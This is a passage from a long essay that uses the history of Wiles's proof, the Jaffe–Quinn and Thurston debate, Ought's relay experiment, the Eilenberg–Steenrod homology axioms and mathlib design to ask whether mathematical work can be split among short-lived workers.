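The weak point was the upper bound on the Selmer group. In 1991 Wiles had put aside his own approach in favour of a construction by Matthias Flach, which he hoped to extend to an Euler system. An Euler system is a large family of compatible objects that together limit the group's size. Questions from Nicholas Katz and Luc Illusie, who read this part, led Wiles to discover in the autumn of 1993 that the construction was incomplete and might be wrong.

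The damage was limited because the steps had separate statements. Rubin and Silverberg's report went to press just after Wiles acknowledged the problem. It lists the steps as conjectures that each imply the next, and identifies which results depended on the missing bound. Fermat's Last Theorem depended on that bound, but Wiles had still produced the first infinite family of modular elliptic curves that differ from one another even over the complex numbers.

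Repairing the gap took much more knowledge than locating it in the chain. Wiles told NOVA that a mathematician would need two or three months of study just to understand the error. Richard Taylor joined him in January 1994. They failed to repair the Euler system, then tried an argument with p = 2, which stalled at the end of August. Taylor was not convinced that the Euler system was beyond repair, so Wiles took one last look at it in September, partly to state exactly why it failed.

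On 19 September Wiles realized that he could complete the approach he had abandoned in 1991 by showing that T was a complete intersection, which roughly means that it can be described with as many equations as variables. He saw how to do this by allowing extra primes into the level and joining the resulting rings into a simpler one. The idea used a result that Ehud de Shalit had explained to him at the Cambridge conference. It also used a choice of extra primes that Wiles had made almost unconsciously while giving a lecture at Princeton earlier that year. Henri Darmon had urged him in February to explain part of the old approach in public. Wiles had ignored the suggestion that he reconsider the approach, but later thought that the suggestion had influenced him. He and Taylor checked the details over the next few days.

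### Dividing a problem and reformulating it

With hindsight, the proof looks like a tree of subquestions, but nobody drew up the tree in advance. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from two results, that Frey's curve cannot be modular and that every semistable elliptic curve is modular. The second result in turn rests on the theorem of Langlands and Tunnell, the lifting argument and the switch from 3 to 5. Taniyama and Shimura were not working on Fermat's equation, Mazur wanted to understand Hida's families, and Langlands and Tunnell proved their theorem before Frey made the connection.

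Ramakrishna's task was a subquestion because Wiles knew why he needed the result before he asked for it, and he put the answer into a proof he was already planning. Frey, by contrast, passed on a new question without knowing how to answer it. Anyone who took it up didn't need to think about Fermat, and the proof could continue without the answer going back to Frey.

Reformulation can also make a problem look harder. A lemma is normally easier to prove than the theorem it serves, but the modularity conjecture covers infinitely many curves that have nothing to do with Fermat's equation. Even Ribet, who had proved the link, thought nobody could prove the conjecture. A worker asked to divide Fermat's problem into easier parts would have had little reason to suggest the conjecture, and judges looking for signs of progress might well have rejected it. Its advantage was that it belonged to an active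 subject with more methods available. Wiles also liked that partial results would be worth having even if he never reached Fermat's Last Theorem.

Frey's step is the one short-lived workers could most plausibly have made. Writing down the curve and calculating its discriminant takes a few minutes, and Hellegouarch had already studied similar curves. The worker would also have to know enough about modular curves to find the discriminant suspicious. Few people knew that much in 1985, but a model trained on the mathematical literature might.

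It is harder to see how they could have done Wiles's part. He used some results as lemmas in the full sense, because he needed only their statements. For others, he had to know the methods well enough to change them. Several advances came when he noticed that something from another subject fitted a problem he had been thinking about for years. This supports the view that the links came together in one mind, though other people had introduced most of the central concepts.

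This case is much weaker evidence that Wiles had to work in isolation. He kept the project secret to avoid attention, and Ribet considered such long secrecy unprecedented. Wiles had believed the faulty argument since autumn 1992, but outside readers found the problem within months of the announcement. Talking to the right expert earlier might have saved him time.

Once the proof was complete, others could build on it without repeating his search. By 2001 Christophe Breuil, Brian Conrad, Fred Diamond and Taylor had extended the method to every elliptic curve over the rational numbers. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), an Anthropic model took 11 days in 2026 to write out a 1995 version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

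## Whether mathematical understanding can be passed on in writing

Wiles got several of the ideas behind his proof in conversation, at a conference and while giving a lecture. Short-lived workers would have only messages from earlier workers, so the case for a tree of subquestions depends on how much of their knowledge mathematicians can put into writing. Some of the best-known mathematicians of the time debated this in 1993 and 1994, after a proposal about how to publish work without proofs.

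### Jaffe and Quinn's division of labour

Arthur Jaffe, a mathematical physicist, and Frank Quinn, a topologist, worried about string theory's influence on mathematics. Physicists such as Edward Witten were making striking mathematical claims without proving them, and some mathematicians had begun to follow their example. In *Theoretical mathematics*, Jaffe and Quinn called such speculative work "theoretical", by analogy with theoretical physics, and work with full proofs "rigorous". They compared proofs to experiments, since both show which speculations are right. Physicists had split into theorists and experimenters by about 1900, and Jaffe and Quinn thought mathematicians could do something similar if they agreed on some rules.

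Most of their examples are warnings. In 1954 Andrey Kolmogorov announced that many regular motions of an idealized mechanical system survive a small disturbance, and outlined an argument. The outline touched on the main ideas, but most mathematicians thought it was too thin to reconstruct a proof from. Vladimir Arnold and Jürgen Moser gave complete proofs only in 1959 and 1962. In 1973 Roland Dobrushin and Robert Minlos announced a result in quantum field theory that Jaffe himself was trying to prove with James Glimm and Thomas Spencer. Two years later no proof had appeared, so the three resumed their work and eventually found two proofs. Dobrushin and Minlos then retracted their announcement.

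Such delays can last longer because mathematicians rarely give credit twice for the same result. Once somebody famous has claimed a theorem, whoever supplies the missing proof seems to be merely filling in details. Jaffe and Quinn thought this had happened with William Thurston's theorem about three-dimensional spaces. In their account, Thurston gave "beautiful but insufficient hints" and never fully published the proof, which made the theorem a roadblock for many researchers.

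They wanted authors to label unproved material by writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and ideally to put a warning in the title. They also wanted a major share of the credit to go to whoever proved the result, and journals to stop publishing announcements, except as summaries of papers that had already been reviewed.

Under these rules, one person could make a conjecture and another could prove it, sharing only a written statement. A worker in a tree of subquestions receives a lemma in much the same way. The arrangement assumes that the statement contains what the next person needs.

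### Thurston on what mathematicians pass on

Thurston (1993), a Fields medallist known for his visual approach to geometry, replied at length in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, where he asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. The popular picture, in which they start from given definitions and look for proofs of given statements, doesn't explain where the questions come from. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof that four colours are enough for any map, which used a massive computer calculation, was controversial. Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the result, and that people wanted a proof they could understand. People wanted this again with some of the AI proofs of 2026.

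His main example is the derivative, which measures how fast a function changes. He lists seven ways to think of it, which can be tried out on the function x² at x = 3, where the derivative is 6:

| Way of thinking | What the derivative is | For x² at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitesimal | The ratio of an infinitely small change in the function to the change in x that causes it | A change dx adds 6 dx + dx², and the ratio is infinitely close to 6 |
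| Symbolic | Whatever the rules of calculation give | xⁿ becomes nxⁿ⁻¹, so x² becomes 2x, which is 6 |
| Logical | The number d such that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 that keeps the average slope within ε of d for all nonzero changes smaller than δ | Over a change h the average slope is 6 + h, so δ = ε works |
| Geometric | The slope of the tangent | The line y = 6x − 9 touches the graph |
| Rate | The speed at an instant | Something that has moved x² metres after x seconds is moving at 6 metres per second |
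| Approximation | The best linear approximation nearby | (3 + h)² is close to 9 + 6h, with an error of h² |
| Microscopic | What one sees under stronger and stronger microscopes | Near the point (3, 9), the graph looks more and more like a straight line of slope 6 |

These are ways of thinking, not rival definitions like those of compactness. Thurston remembered learning each one as something new and spending time reconciling it with the others. He warned that the differences between them "start to evaporate" when someone translates them into formal definitions. The differences matter because each way of thinking suggests different next steps. For example, someone who thinks of the derivative as an approximation can extend it to functions of several variables more easily than someone who thinks of it only as the slope of a line.

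The list could go on indefinitely. As number 37, Thurston gives a description of the derivative that begins with "the Lagrangian section of the cotangent bundle", which is clear to some geometers but intimidating to most other people. His preprint also mistakenly has a δ in place of an ε in the formula for the logical version. Anyone who already has the idea will easily correct this, but a worker who had only the formula might not notice.

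Thurston thought that ideas spread very quickly among people who already think alike. Within a subfield, one person can often explain the proof of an important theorem to another in minutes. The same proof takes an hour to present in a talk, and experts in the subfield need a few hours, or perhaps days, to read it as a paper of 15 or 20 pages. In person, people draw, gesture and interrupt, so they can spend the time on whatever the listener finds hard. Writers have to translate their ideas into symbols and logic, which readers then try to translate back into ideas.

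By these estimates, a worker with fifteen minutes would have time to learn the idea from a colleague but not to read the paper. The quick explanation works only because both people have spent years in the subfield. Thurston thought that most of the audience at a typical departmental talk got little from it, and that many might be lost after five minutes and sit silently through the other 55.

HCH has an advantage here, because all its workers are copies of one person. They would think more alike than any two colleagues do, and could perhaps leave one another very short notes. But this helps only with ideas the person had before the tree started, because an idea that one copy forms during its fifteen minutes is new to all the others.

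Thurston also described a slower kind of loss. A group that meets regularly can keep its ideas alive for years, even if its papers contain mostly formalism. Newcomers take the papers more literally, so the formalism gradually displaces the ideas. A good name can help, as when the word "manifold", for a space that looks like ordinary flat space near each point, replaced a condition that took several lines and ten determinants to state.

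### Foliations and geometrization

Thurston drew on two periods of his career. The first began when he was a graduate student and started to work on foliations, which divide a space into thin layers. He quickly proved a series of major theorems and published the most important ones in the usual dense style. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising others to stay out because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He believed many approachable questions remained. He blamed his papers, which assumed a background few readers had and made cryptic remarks about such things as the "helical wobble of a foliation". He had also thought that people wanted answers from him, when they wanted to understand the subject and prove theorems of their own.

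IPM's *William P. Thurston, 1946-2012* (2012), a notice from an Iranian research institute, gives a simpler reason why mathematicians left the field. Thurston had answered most of the important open problems, so the whole area "seemed to be finished". If that is right, clearer papers might have led them to leave even faster.

In the mid-1970s Thurston turned to three-dimensional manifolds. He conjectured that all of them can be cut into pieces that each have one of a few standard geometries, and proved this for a large class called Haken manifolds, which is the theorem Jaffe and Quinn complained about. Most topologists then regarded hyperbolic geometry, the most important of these geometries, as an obscure side branch. At a workshop at Bowdoin College in 1980, Thurston could explain some parts of the proof to the topologists in two minutes, while the analysts needed an hour's lecture before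 they began to understand. Other parts were quick to explain to the analysts but not to the topologists, and many took everybody at least an hour.

This time Thurston put most of his effort into teaching people how he thought. Every couple of months he sent notes from a graduate course to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers organized seminars on the notes, and typically reported that they were beautiful but that a single section had taken three weeks. He was also slow to publish some of the proofs he knew, which left theorems for other people to prove. By 1993 many mathematicians could work in the subject, and some had published other proofs of his theorem. He concluded that they had needed his ways of thinking rather than his proof. He correctly expected the full conjecture to need a different proof. Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002–03, using Richard Hamilton's method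 of smoothing out the curvature of a space.

The contrast is suggestive, but the two subjects differed in more than how Thurston explained them, and he was judging his own career. It is also only partly evidence against writing, since people all over the world learned from the notes. But they did so by studying together for weeks, which a worker who has only a day cannot do.

### The replies

In *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, Atiyah agreed that authors should distinguish proofs from plausible arguments, but thought Jaffe and Quinn's attitude would condemn mathematics to "an arthritic old age". He wanted new fields to start in a more "buccaneering" style. One of his examples was W. V. D. Hodge, whose proof of his main theorem was essentially faulty. Better analysts repaired it, but Hodge kept the credit because other mathematicians valued his ideas more than his technique.

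Fourteen other people replied in the same collection, and several rejected the idea of separate groups. Christopher Zeeman wrote that the best mathematicians have always both made conjectures and proved theorems. David Ruelle had heard from Yakov Sinai that Kolmogorov gave lectures amounting to a full proof of a simpler case, though the published outline was thin. This supports Thurston's view that mathematicians convey more in talk than on paper.

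Saunders Mac Lane, one of the founders of category theory, recalled comparing methods with Atiyah in Riyadh in 1982. Mac Lane began by getting the definitions he needed, then worked with them to see what might be true. Atiyah thought hard about a vague situation, tried to guess what he might find, and reached the definitions only near the end. Mac Lane concluded that methods differ but the goal, theorems with proofs, is the same. The difference matters more when people want to divide the work, because someone using Atiyah's method has no settled terms for explaining the problem to others in writing until most of the thinking is done.

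Lemma-level decomposition depends on researchers using results whose proofs they don't understand. René Thom thought this unethical, except when the aim was to disprove the result. A strict version of his rule would exclude much of modern mathematics, including many uses of the classification of the finite simple groups, from which all finite groups are built. Jaffe and Quinn had held up its proof, which fills an estimated 15,000 journal pages, as a success. Daniel Gorenstein had drawn up a programme for it and divided the work among an informal team. But Morris Hirsch, another respondent, had heard that some of the pieces were never completed, and asked, "Who's in charge here, anyway?" Mac Lane confirmed that a small part was still unpublished. He credited the result more to several people's insights than to the programme.

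Jaffe and Quinn replied to Thurston separately in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*. They thought he was describing the understanding a teacher wants students to have, which is enough to appreciate a subject but usually not enough to develop it further. They agreed that papers are a poor introduction, but also called them the "whetstones" that give mastery its final edge. They added that a mathematician of Thurston's power should be careful about generalizing from his own experience, since most mathematicians rely on the literature, especially those who work far from the main centres or use results from earlier generations.

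Thurston disagreed most directly with Jaffe and Quinn about Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Thurston had written in October 1993 that experts quickly came to believe the proof because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. By December the details were still inconclusive, and Jaffe and Quinn insisted that written documents "really are primary". They were right about checking, since readers of the manuscript found the gap in the proof, though those readers were experts who could ask Wiles questions.

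### Whether Thurston speaks for mathematicians

Thurston's essay became much more widely quoted than the article he was answering. Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says?*, found over 900 citations of its four editions. They object that philosophers and educators quote it as if it were the collective wisdom of mathematicians. They point out that Thurston was defending himself against a charge of claiming credit he had not earned. He also warned readers not to assume that there is a uniform practice of proof. Vladimir Voevodsky, another Fields medallist, for example, preferred to have a computer check his arguments.

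Hanna and Larvor read the argument as strictly applying only to the rare case where one person's ideas are ahead of everyone who might check them. This limit makes the argument a poor guide to school teaching. It matters less for the question of new concepts, because someone who has just found one is often in that position.

Surveys support the point that no mathematician can speak for all the others. Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked 112 mathematicians to rate a short proof from a book of proofs famous for their beauty. Sa, Alcock and colleagues (2023) report in *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?* that 60.4% rated it below the middle of the scale for beauty and 31.5% above. Hanna and Larvor describe another survey, in which 29 of 109 mathematicians accepted an undergraduate-level argument about the integral of 1/x as valid and the other 80 rejected it, for three different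 reasons. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report on a survey of nearly 100 mathematicians in which 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% a purely visual one. More than 98% agreed about the other three items, accepting two ordinary textbook proofs and rejecting an argument based only on examples.

Later researchers found more agreement when they asked people to compare items instead of rating them. People may be better at comparing proofs than at rating them, just as they are better at judging which of two rooms is hotter than at estimating a temperature. Using paired comparisons of mathematical items, Sa and colleagues found agreement about beauty within and between groups of British mathematicians, Chinese mathematicians and British undergraduates. Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, in *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, found extremely high agreement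 among 38 mathematicians about which proofs of the same statement explained it better. Some of the earlier disagreement may therefore have come from people using the rating scales differently. These surveys are a reason not to generalize from Thurston alone, but they don't show that he was wrong, because none of them tested whether mathematicians learn more from talk than from paper.

### Ought's relay experiment

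A more direct test is to give people a stranger's notes and very little time. Ought, the organisation behind the best-known account of factored cognition, tried this between September and November 2018, and Goldhaber and Evans describe the results in *Solving math problems by relay*. The 103 volunteers were programmers who worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematical insight and a working program. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had not seen the earlier work. A relay ended when a player found the answer the website accepted.

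The players started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for a total of 48 hours, or about 288 turns, which is an average of 72 minutes per problem. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so the average might have been enough for many of them. But the players spread their turns unevenly, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans conclude that relays with inexperienced players are "probably" less efficient than working alone. They hedge because they made no rigorous comparison and the players might have improved with practice.

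"Prize Strings" took only three turns. It asks how many 30-day attendance records have at most one late arrival and no run of three absences. A program can extend the count by a day using just six numbers, one for each combination of late arrivals so far (none or one) and consecutive absences at the end (none, one or two). Those numbers are easy to hand over, unlike the "wide" state that a commenter on Yudkowsky's post expected in creative science.

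The longest chain, of 41 people, failed on "Pandigital Step Numbers", which is the problem of counting the numbers below 10⁴⁰ that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits always differ by 1. The program kept track of which digits had appeared, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as missing. The error was still there when the chain ended after nearly seven hours, and it probably contributed to the failure. A simple test might have exposed it, because the only ten-digit number of this kind is 9876543210, and a program that fails to record the leading 9 would reject it. A ten-minute worker who knew nothing about the code could have counted the ten-digit cases by hand, but only if someone had thought to ask for it.

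One participant reported that some problems were handed over with ten pages of notes and no clear next step, and that in a few cases reading the notes took the whole ten-minute turn. Turns went best when an earlier player had set a task that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was harder to turn into a separate task, because it often required understanding both the problem and the program. Players tried to make their notes easier to use by, for example, labelling entries in square brackets and crossing things out. In at least one document, they also wrote down a plan to reserve some turns for tidying up.

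The participant compared the relay to returning to one's own project after a break without good notes. If the comparison is fair, even copies of one person would need time to catch up. More explanation doesn't always help. The relay write-up discusses *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, which reports an experiment in which people could pass on only limited advice about using a tool. Passing on a theory of how the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because that person stopped experimenting too soon. A partly correct concept from an earlier worker might have the same effect.

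The relay tested whether strangers can continue one another's work on a puzzle with clear terms and an answer that a website can check. Nobody had to build a theory or decide whether a definition was worth keeping. Players could also see the whole problem and all the notes, which workers in a tree of subquestions cannot. In 2019 Ought moved on to experiments with software called Mosaic, in which people saw only their own subquestion. When a reader asked what the relay had shown about factored cognition, the organiser replied that there wasn't much to conclude, because the problems, the teams or the software could each have caused the failures.

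Research mathematicians have collaborated successfully in writing when they had more time. According to Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers asked in January 2009 whether readers of his blog could solve a problem that did not obviously divide into small tasks. He chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns complete lines in a many-dimensional version of noughts and crosses, and the readers found a new proof in the comments. They could follow the entire discussion, come back the next day and ask what somebody had meant. They also had a precise statement to prove from the start.

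## How a good definition lets later work be divided

In Ought's relay, turns went best when a player's task didn't require understanding the rest of the puzzle. Software designers try to arrange this in advance by dividing a program into modules and giving each an interface, a list of operations that other programmers can use without knowing how the module carries them out. In mathematics, an interface is a list of facts about an object that later proofs can use without going back to the object's construction.

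### Parnas's rule

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a program that indexes lines of text. Given the line "rings and ideals", the program also forms "and ideals rings" and "ideals rings and", then prints every version of every line in alphabetical order.

The obvious division follows the order of the work, with separate modules to read the lines, form the shifted versions, sort them and print them. Parnas mentions small experiments in which most programmers seemed to favour roughly this division. But every module works directly on the same stored text, with four characters packed into each unit of memory, so every module has to change if the text is stored differently. The programmers also have to design the shared tables together before they can work separately.

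In Parnas's alternative, only one module contains the storage details. The others request, say, the second character of the third word of line 1, and receive "d". A change in storage then affects only that module, and separate work can start earlier because a few operations are easier to agree on than a set of tables. Parnas's rule is to list the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and to hide each one inside a module.

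A good programmer could write this program in a week or two, so the example illustrates the rule but doesn't show how much work it saves on a large project. Parnas also found a mistake in his own interface. It fixed the order of the shifted lines, though no other module needed a fixed order, and so ruled out a version that produces them in alphabetical order from the start.

Dividing a question into steps for short-lived workers is natural but risky, because the steps may all depend on the same details.

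### What homology measures

Homology is a useful mathematical example because its interface came decades after the first constructions, and the people who wrote it explained why they needed it. Homology assigns a group Hₙ(X) to each space X and each dimension n. H₀ records the separate pieces of X. H₁ records loops, where a loop is zero if it is the edge of a patch of surface in X. H₂ does the same for closed surfaces, so it detects hollow spaces. A torus has two independent loops, one around the ring and one around the tube, so its H₁ consists of pairs of integers.

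The classical construction cuts X into triangles and their counterparts in other dimensions. It gives each piece a direction, forms sums of pieces, and keeps the sums that have no edge, treating those that are themselves edges as zero. The result must not depend on how X is cut up. According to Eilenberg and Steenrod's *Foundations of Algebraic Topology* (1952), mathematicians took about thirty years to find a fully satisfactory proof that it doesn't. They add that calculating with triangles takes too long to be practical, even for a torus.

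In *Axiomatic Approach to Homology Theory* (1945), Samuel Eilenberg and Norman Steenrod proposed to start from a list of properties instead, and gave seven axioms. The axioms use groups Hₙ(X, A), in which anything inside a chosen part A of the space X is treated as zero. A piece of X with an edge can therefore count, as long as the edge lies in A, and a boundary map sends the piece to its edge in Hₙ₋₁(A). Every continuous map between spaces induces a map between their groups.

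| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Identity | Leaving every point of a space where it is induces the map that leaves every group element where it is |
| Composition | Doing one map of spaces after another induces the two group maps, one after the other |
| Boundary | Taking an edge and then applying a map gives the same result as applying the map first |
| Exactness | In the sequence … → Hₙ(A) → Hₙ(X) → Hₙ(X, A) → Hₙ₋₁(A) → …, the elements that arrive at each group are exactly those that the next map sends to 0 |
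| Homotopy | Two maps induce the same group map if one deforms continuously into the other |
| Excision | Removing an open region that lies well inside A from both X and A does not change Hₙ(X, A) |
| Dimension | For a single point, Hₙ is 0 unless n is 0 |

### The circle, from the axioms alone

We can choose the H₀ of a point freely, and the usual choice is the integers, Z. To find H₁ of a circle C, we divide it into an upper arc U and a lower arc L that meet at the points p and q.

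1. An arc shrinks to any of its points. By the homotopy axiom, its groups are those of a point: H₀ is Z and the rest are 0.
2. For p and q together, excision and exactness give one copy of Z for each point. H₀ therefore consists of pairs of integers (a, b), and the other groups are 0.
3. Exactness for U and its two ends gives 0 → H₁(U, {p, q}) → Z² → Z. The last map sends (a, b) to a + b, because both points lie in the same arc. It sends exactly the pairs (a, −a) to 0, and these form a copy of Z, so H₁(U, {p, q}) is Z.
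4. Removing the middle of L from the circle leaves U with a short tail at each end, and the tails shrink to p and q. By excision and homotopy, H₁(C, L) is the same as H₁(U, {p, q}), which is Z.
5. Exactness for C and L gives 0 → H₁(C) → Z → H₀(L) → H₀(C). The last map sends only 0 to 0, since shrinking the whole circle to a point afterwards gives back all of H₀(L). The map before it must therefore send everything to 0, so H₁(C) is Z.

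The integer counts how many times a loop goes around the circle. The same argument, which doesn't involve triangles, works for a sphere, with two caps in place of the arcs and the equator in place of the two points. It gives H₂ = Z and H₁ = 0, and it extends to spheres of any dimension. *Ma 151a Workshop 2* sets a version of the calculation as a student exercise in five parts.

### How two people can work apart

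Someone who knows only the axioms and the circle's homology groups can prove Brouwer's theorem that every continuous map f from a disc to itself leaves some point fixed. Suppose f moved every point. Sending each x to the point where the ray from f(x) through x leaves the disc would then give a continuous map from the disc to its rim that fixes every rim point. Including the rim in the disc and then applying this map would also fix every rim point, so the corresponding maps Z → 0 → Z on H₁ would together send every integer to itself. This is impossible because the middle group is 0, so they send every integer to 0.

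Somebody else can construct a homology theory and check that it satisfies the seven axioms without having heard of Brouwer's theorem. Before the axioms, anyone who finished a proof in one theory had to check whether it also worked in the others. With four theories and 50 theorems, that could mean 200 proofs. The axioms reduce this to 50 proofs and 28 checks, seven for each theory.

Albrecht Dold and René Thom, in a theorem published in 1956, used the axioms for homology to show that certain homotopy groups are homology groups. Spanier (1958), in *Book Reviews*, explains that they started with a polyhedron X and built a much larger space, called its infinite symmetric product. They then took that space's homotopy groups, which classify the ways of mapping spheres into it, and showed that these groups, regarded as depending on X, satisfy the axioms. Eilenberg and Steenrod had already proved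 that any two theories satisfying the axioms with the same H₀ for a point agree on polyhedra, so the new groups had to be the homology groups of X.

### Fifty years of constructions

Weibel's *History of Homological Algebra* traces the subject to Bernhard Riemann in 1857 and Enrico Betti in 1871, and its rigorous development to Henri Poincaré in 1895. For the next thirty years, mathematicians worked with numbers that describe the holes in a space. Emmy Noether pointed out in 1925 that the natural object to study was a group. Over the next decade, at least seven people invented homology theories for more general spaces, each with its own construction. Witold Hurewicz introduced exact sequences in a short abstract in 1941. Eilenberg added another theory, singular homology, in 1944, and the axioms followed a year later.

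This supports the claim that people can divide the work only after someone has found the right concept, but the claim is too strong as a general rule. Mathematicians had divided work on homology for decades before the axioms. In 1923, for example, Hermann Künneth showed how to calculate the Betti numbers of a product of two spaces from those of its factors. The axioms made such results easier to reuse.

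As with schemes, the history can't show that a tree of subquestions would have failed. By 1945, much of the work of finding the axioms looks easy to divide. Eilenberg and Steenrod remark that every axiom was already a theorem of the classical theory. Some workers could have listed the theorems that the rival theories shared. Others could have looked for a small set sufficient to calculate the groups of a sphere, or removed one axiom at a time to see what went wrong. Without the dimension axiom, for instance, one can relabel every Hₙ as Hₙ₊₁ and the other six axioms still hold.

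The same questions would have been much harder in 1930. Six of the seven axioms involve induced maps. Mathematicians had used these maps since Poincaré, but by Eilenberg and Steenrod's account, they had no name or formal status for at least 35 years. Exactness was still six separate facts, scattered through the proofs of other results. Experts had a picture of what a homology theory should be, but it was too imprecise to use in writing, so workers who had only the published papers would not have had it.

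Finding the list also took an unusual reason to look for it. Eilenberg and Steenrod were writing a textbook, and had to reconcile a rigorous theory that was hard to calculate with and an intuitive one that was easy to calculate with. Others had already given axioms for single stages of the construction. Walther Mayer had isolated the last step, which is pure algebra, and Albert Tucker had described the cut-up spaces from which the middle steps start. Treating the stages separately resembles the division by steps that Parnas advised against. Eilenberg and Steenrod instead gave axioms for the whole passage from spaces to groups, which hid every stage.

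A tree of workers following Parnas's rule might have made the same choice, since by then the construction was clearly the part that kept changing. But they would have known this only because several mathematicians had spent years inventing different constructions. This favours the community view, at least for interfaces that summarize what rival approaches have in common.

### Where the interface leaks

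An interface leaks when people who rely on it have to learn about the construction behind it. Eilenberg and Steenrod stated in 1945 that Eduard Čech's theory satisfied all seven axioms, but their book corrected this. Čech's theory approximates a space by finer and finer coverings and takes a limit. Exactness holds for each approximation but can fail in the limit, and the book gives an example of a compact space for which it fails with integer coefficients. It does hold for compact spaces if the coefficients come from a field such as the rational numbers. So anyone repeating step 5 above for a complicated space in Čech's theory has to know which coefficients are in use and why they matter.

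Two theories that satisfy all the axioms can still disagree about spaces that can't be cut into triangles. One example starts with the graph of sin(1/x) for x between 0 and 1, which oscillates ever faster near 0. Adding the vertical segment it approaches and joining the two ends with an arc gives a space that looks like a closed loop. Čech's theory detects one hole in it, but singular homology detects none, because it relies on continuous paths and no path can get through the oscillations. Anyone who wants the homology of this space therefore has to ask which theory is meant.

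Milnor points out in *On Axiomatic Homology Theory* that the seven axioms do not determine the homology of a space made of infinitely many separate pieces. Ioan James and J. H. C. Whitehead had found theories in which the homology of such a space is not the sum of the homology of its pieces. Milnor added an eighth axiom that requires the two to be equal.

The axioms also omit products, which multiply elements of the related cohomology groups. A torus has the same homology groups as a sphere with two circles attached at one point, but products distinguish the two spaces. *Axioms for a quasi-singular homology theory*, course notes that also start from axioms, calls knowledge of the standard construction "indispensable" for deeper study because of such extra structure. Products are a weaker example of a leak, because Eilenberg and Steenrod thought axioms could be given for them too.

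The list's dimension axiom was too restrictive, like Parnas's fixed order for the shifted lines. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Eilenberg Steenrod axioms and the locality principle* compares this axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, because it looks obvious but dropping it allows very interesting alternatives. Much of what mathematicians had proved from the other six axioms immediately applied to these alternative theories. For example, the calculation for the circle needs only small changes.

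### Less to read and fewer people who understand everything

An interface most obviously reduces how much each person has to read. Eilenberg and Steenrod say that an author can fit the definitions and lemmas of homology into ten pages and prove the main properties within a hundred, but only by ignoring many of the difficulties. The axioms take a few pages, so starting from them shortens the catching-up time that critics of short-lived workers worry about.

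Reducing how much people must read is different from reducing how many people must understand the whole subject. In Ought's relay, shorter notes would have reduced reading time, but players would often still have needed to understand both the puzzle and the program to find a bug. Conversely, a specification might take a week to read and still let each programmer on a project ignore what the others are doing.

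Factored cognition needs people to be able to use a definition, and also to choose one, without knowing everything behind it. Homology is better evidence that they can do the first. Many people could use its axioms without knowing any construction, but the people who wrote and repaired the list had to know the constructions and the theorems that relied on them. Milnor, for instance, could see the gap concerning infinite unions because he knew of theories that satisfied all seven axioms and still gave the wrong groups.

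## Designing and revising definitions in Lean's mathlib

Eilenberg and Steenrod explained their choice of axioms in print, but few mathematicians leave a record of the definitions they tried and dropped. Computer-checked libraries such as mathlib, the main shared library for the proof-checking language Lean, provide one. Users have been building mathlib since 2017, and every change is public, along with who wrote it and who approved it. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, reports in the Xena post *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that mathlib had 2.3 million lines by mid-2026.

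Mathlib contributors mostly formalize existing concepts, so the library is better evidence about how people choose between versions of a concept than about how they think of a new one.

### Limits, division and algebra

In a calculus course, x can approach a number from both sides, from above or from below, or it can go to ∞ or −∞. The values f(x) can behave in the same five ways, which makes 25 kinds of limit. Each kind also needs theorems, and a theorem that combines a limit of f with a limit of g would need 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 versions.

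Mathlib has a single definition of a limit, based on the filters that Henri Cartan introduced for Bourbaki. Each way of approaching a limit is represented by a filter, which is a collection of sets. The filter for x going to ∞ consists of the sets that contain every number beyond some point. A function f tends to a filter G along a filter F if, for every set V in G, the set of inputs that f sends into V is in F. For example, 1/x tends to 0 as x goes to ∞ because every neighbourhood of 0 contains the interval (−ε, ε) for some ε > 0, and 1/x is in that interval for every x > 1/ε.

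One short proof now replaces the 125 separate proofs. Suppose f tends to G along F, and g tends to H along G. For any set W in H, the inputs that g sends into W form a set in G, so the inputs that f sends into that set form a set in F.

Mathlib also changed the definition of a filter. Bourbaki required every member to be nonempty, while mathlib allows the filter that contains all sets, including the empty one. Users can then combine any two conditions without checking that they are compatible, even "x is near 0" and "x is greater than 1". But the theorem that limits are unique has to exclude this filter, because every function tends to every point along it.

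Division by zero involves a similar trade-off. A function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type, and mathlib sets a/0 equal to 0. If division instead required a proof that the denominator is not zero, users would have to supply one every time they wrote a fraction. Setting a/0 to 0 causes no contradiction, because theorems that need a nonzero denominator still require one. For example, a/a = 1 holds only if a is not 0. Other rules become simpler, such as (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c, which holds for every c.

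A formal statement may not mean what a reader expects. In Lean, for example, subtracting one natural number from another always gives a natural number, so 2 − 3 is 0. In *Growing Mathlib*, Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) call using this subtraction by accident a common mistake and describe a prototype program that warns about it.

The third choice concerns algebra. Mathlib arranges structures in a hierarchy, so that a theorem about groups also applies to the addition in any ring. Lean searches this hierarchy to find which structures an object has, and conflicts arise when it can reach the same structure by two routes. For instance, the open sets of the plane can be defined from those of the line or from a distance between points. Both definitions give the same open sets, but Lean may need a proof of this before it can apply a theorem about one to the other.

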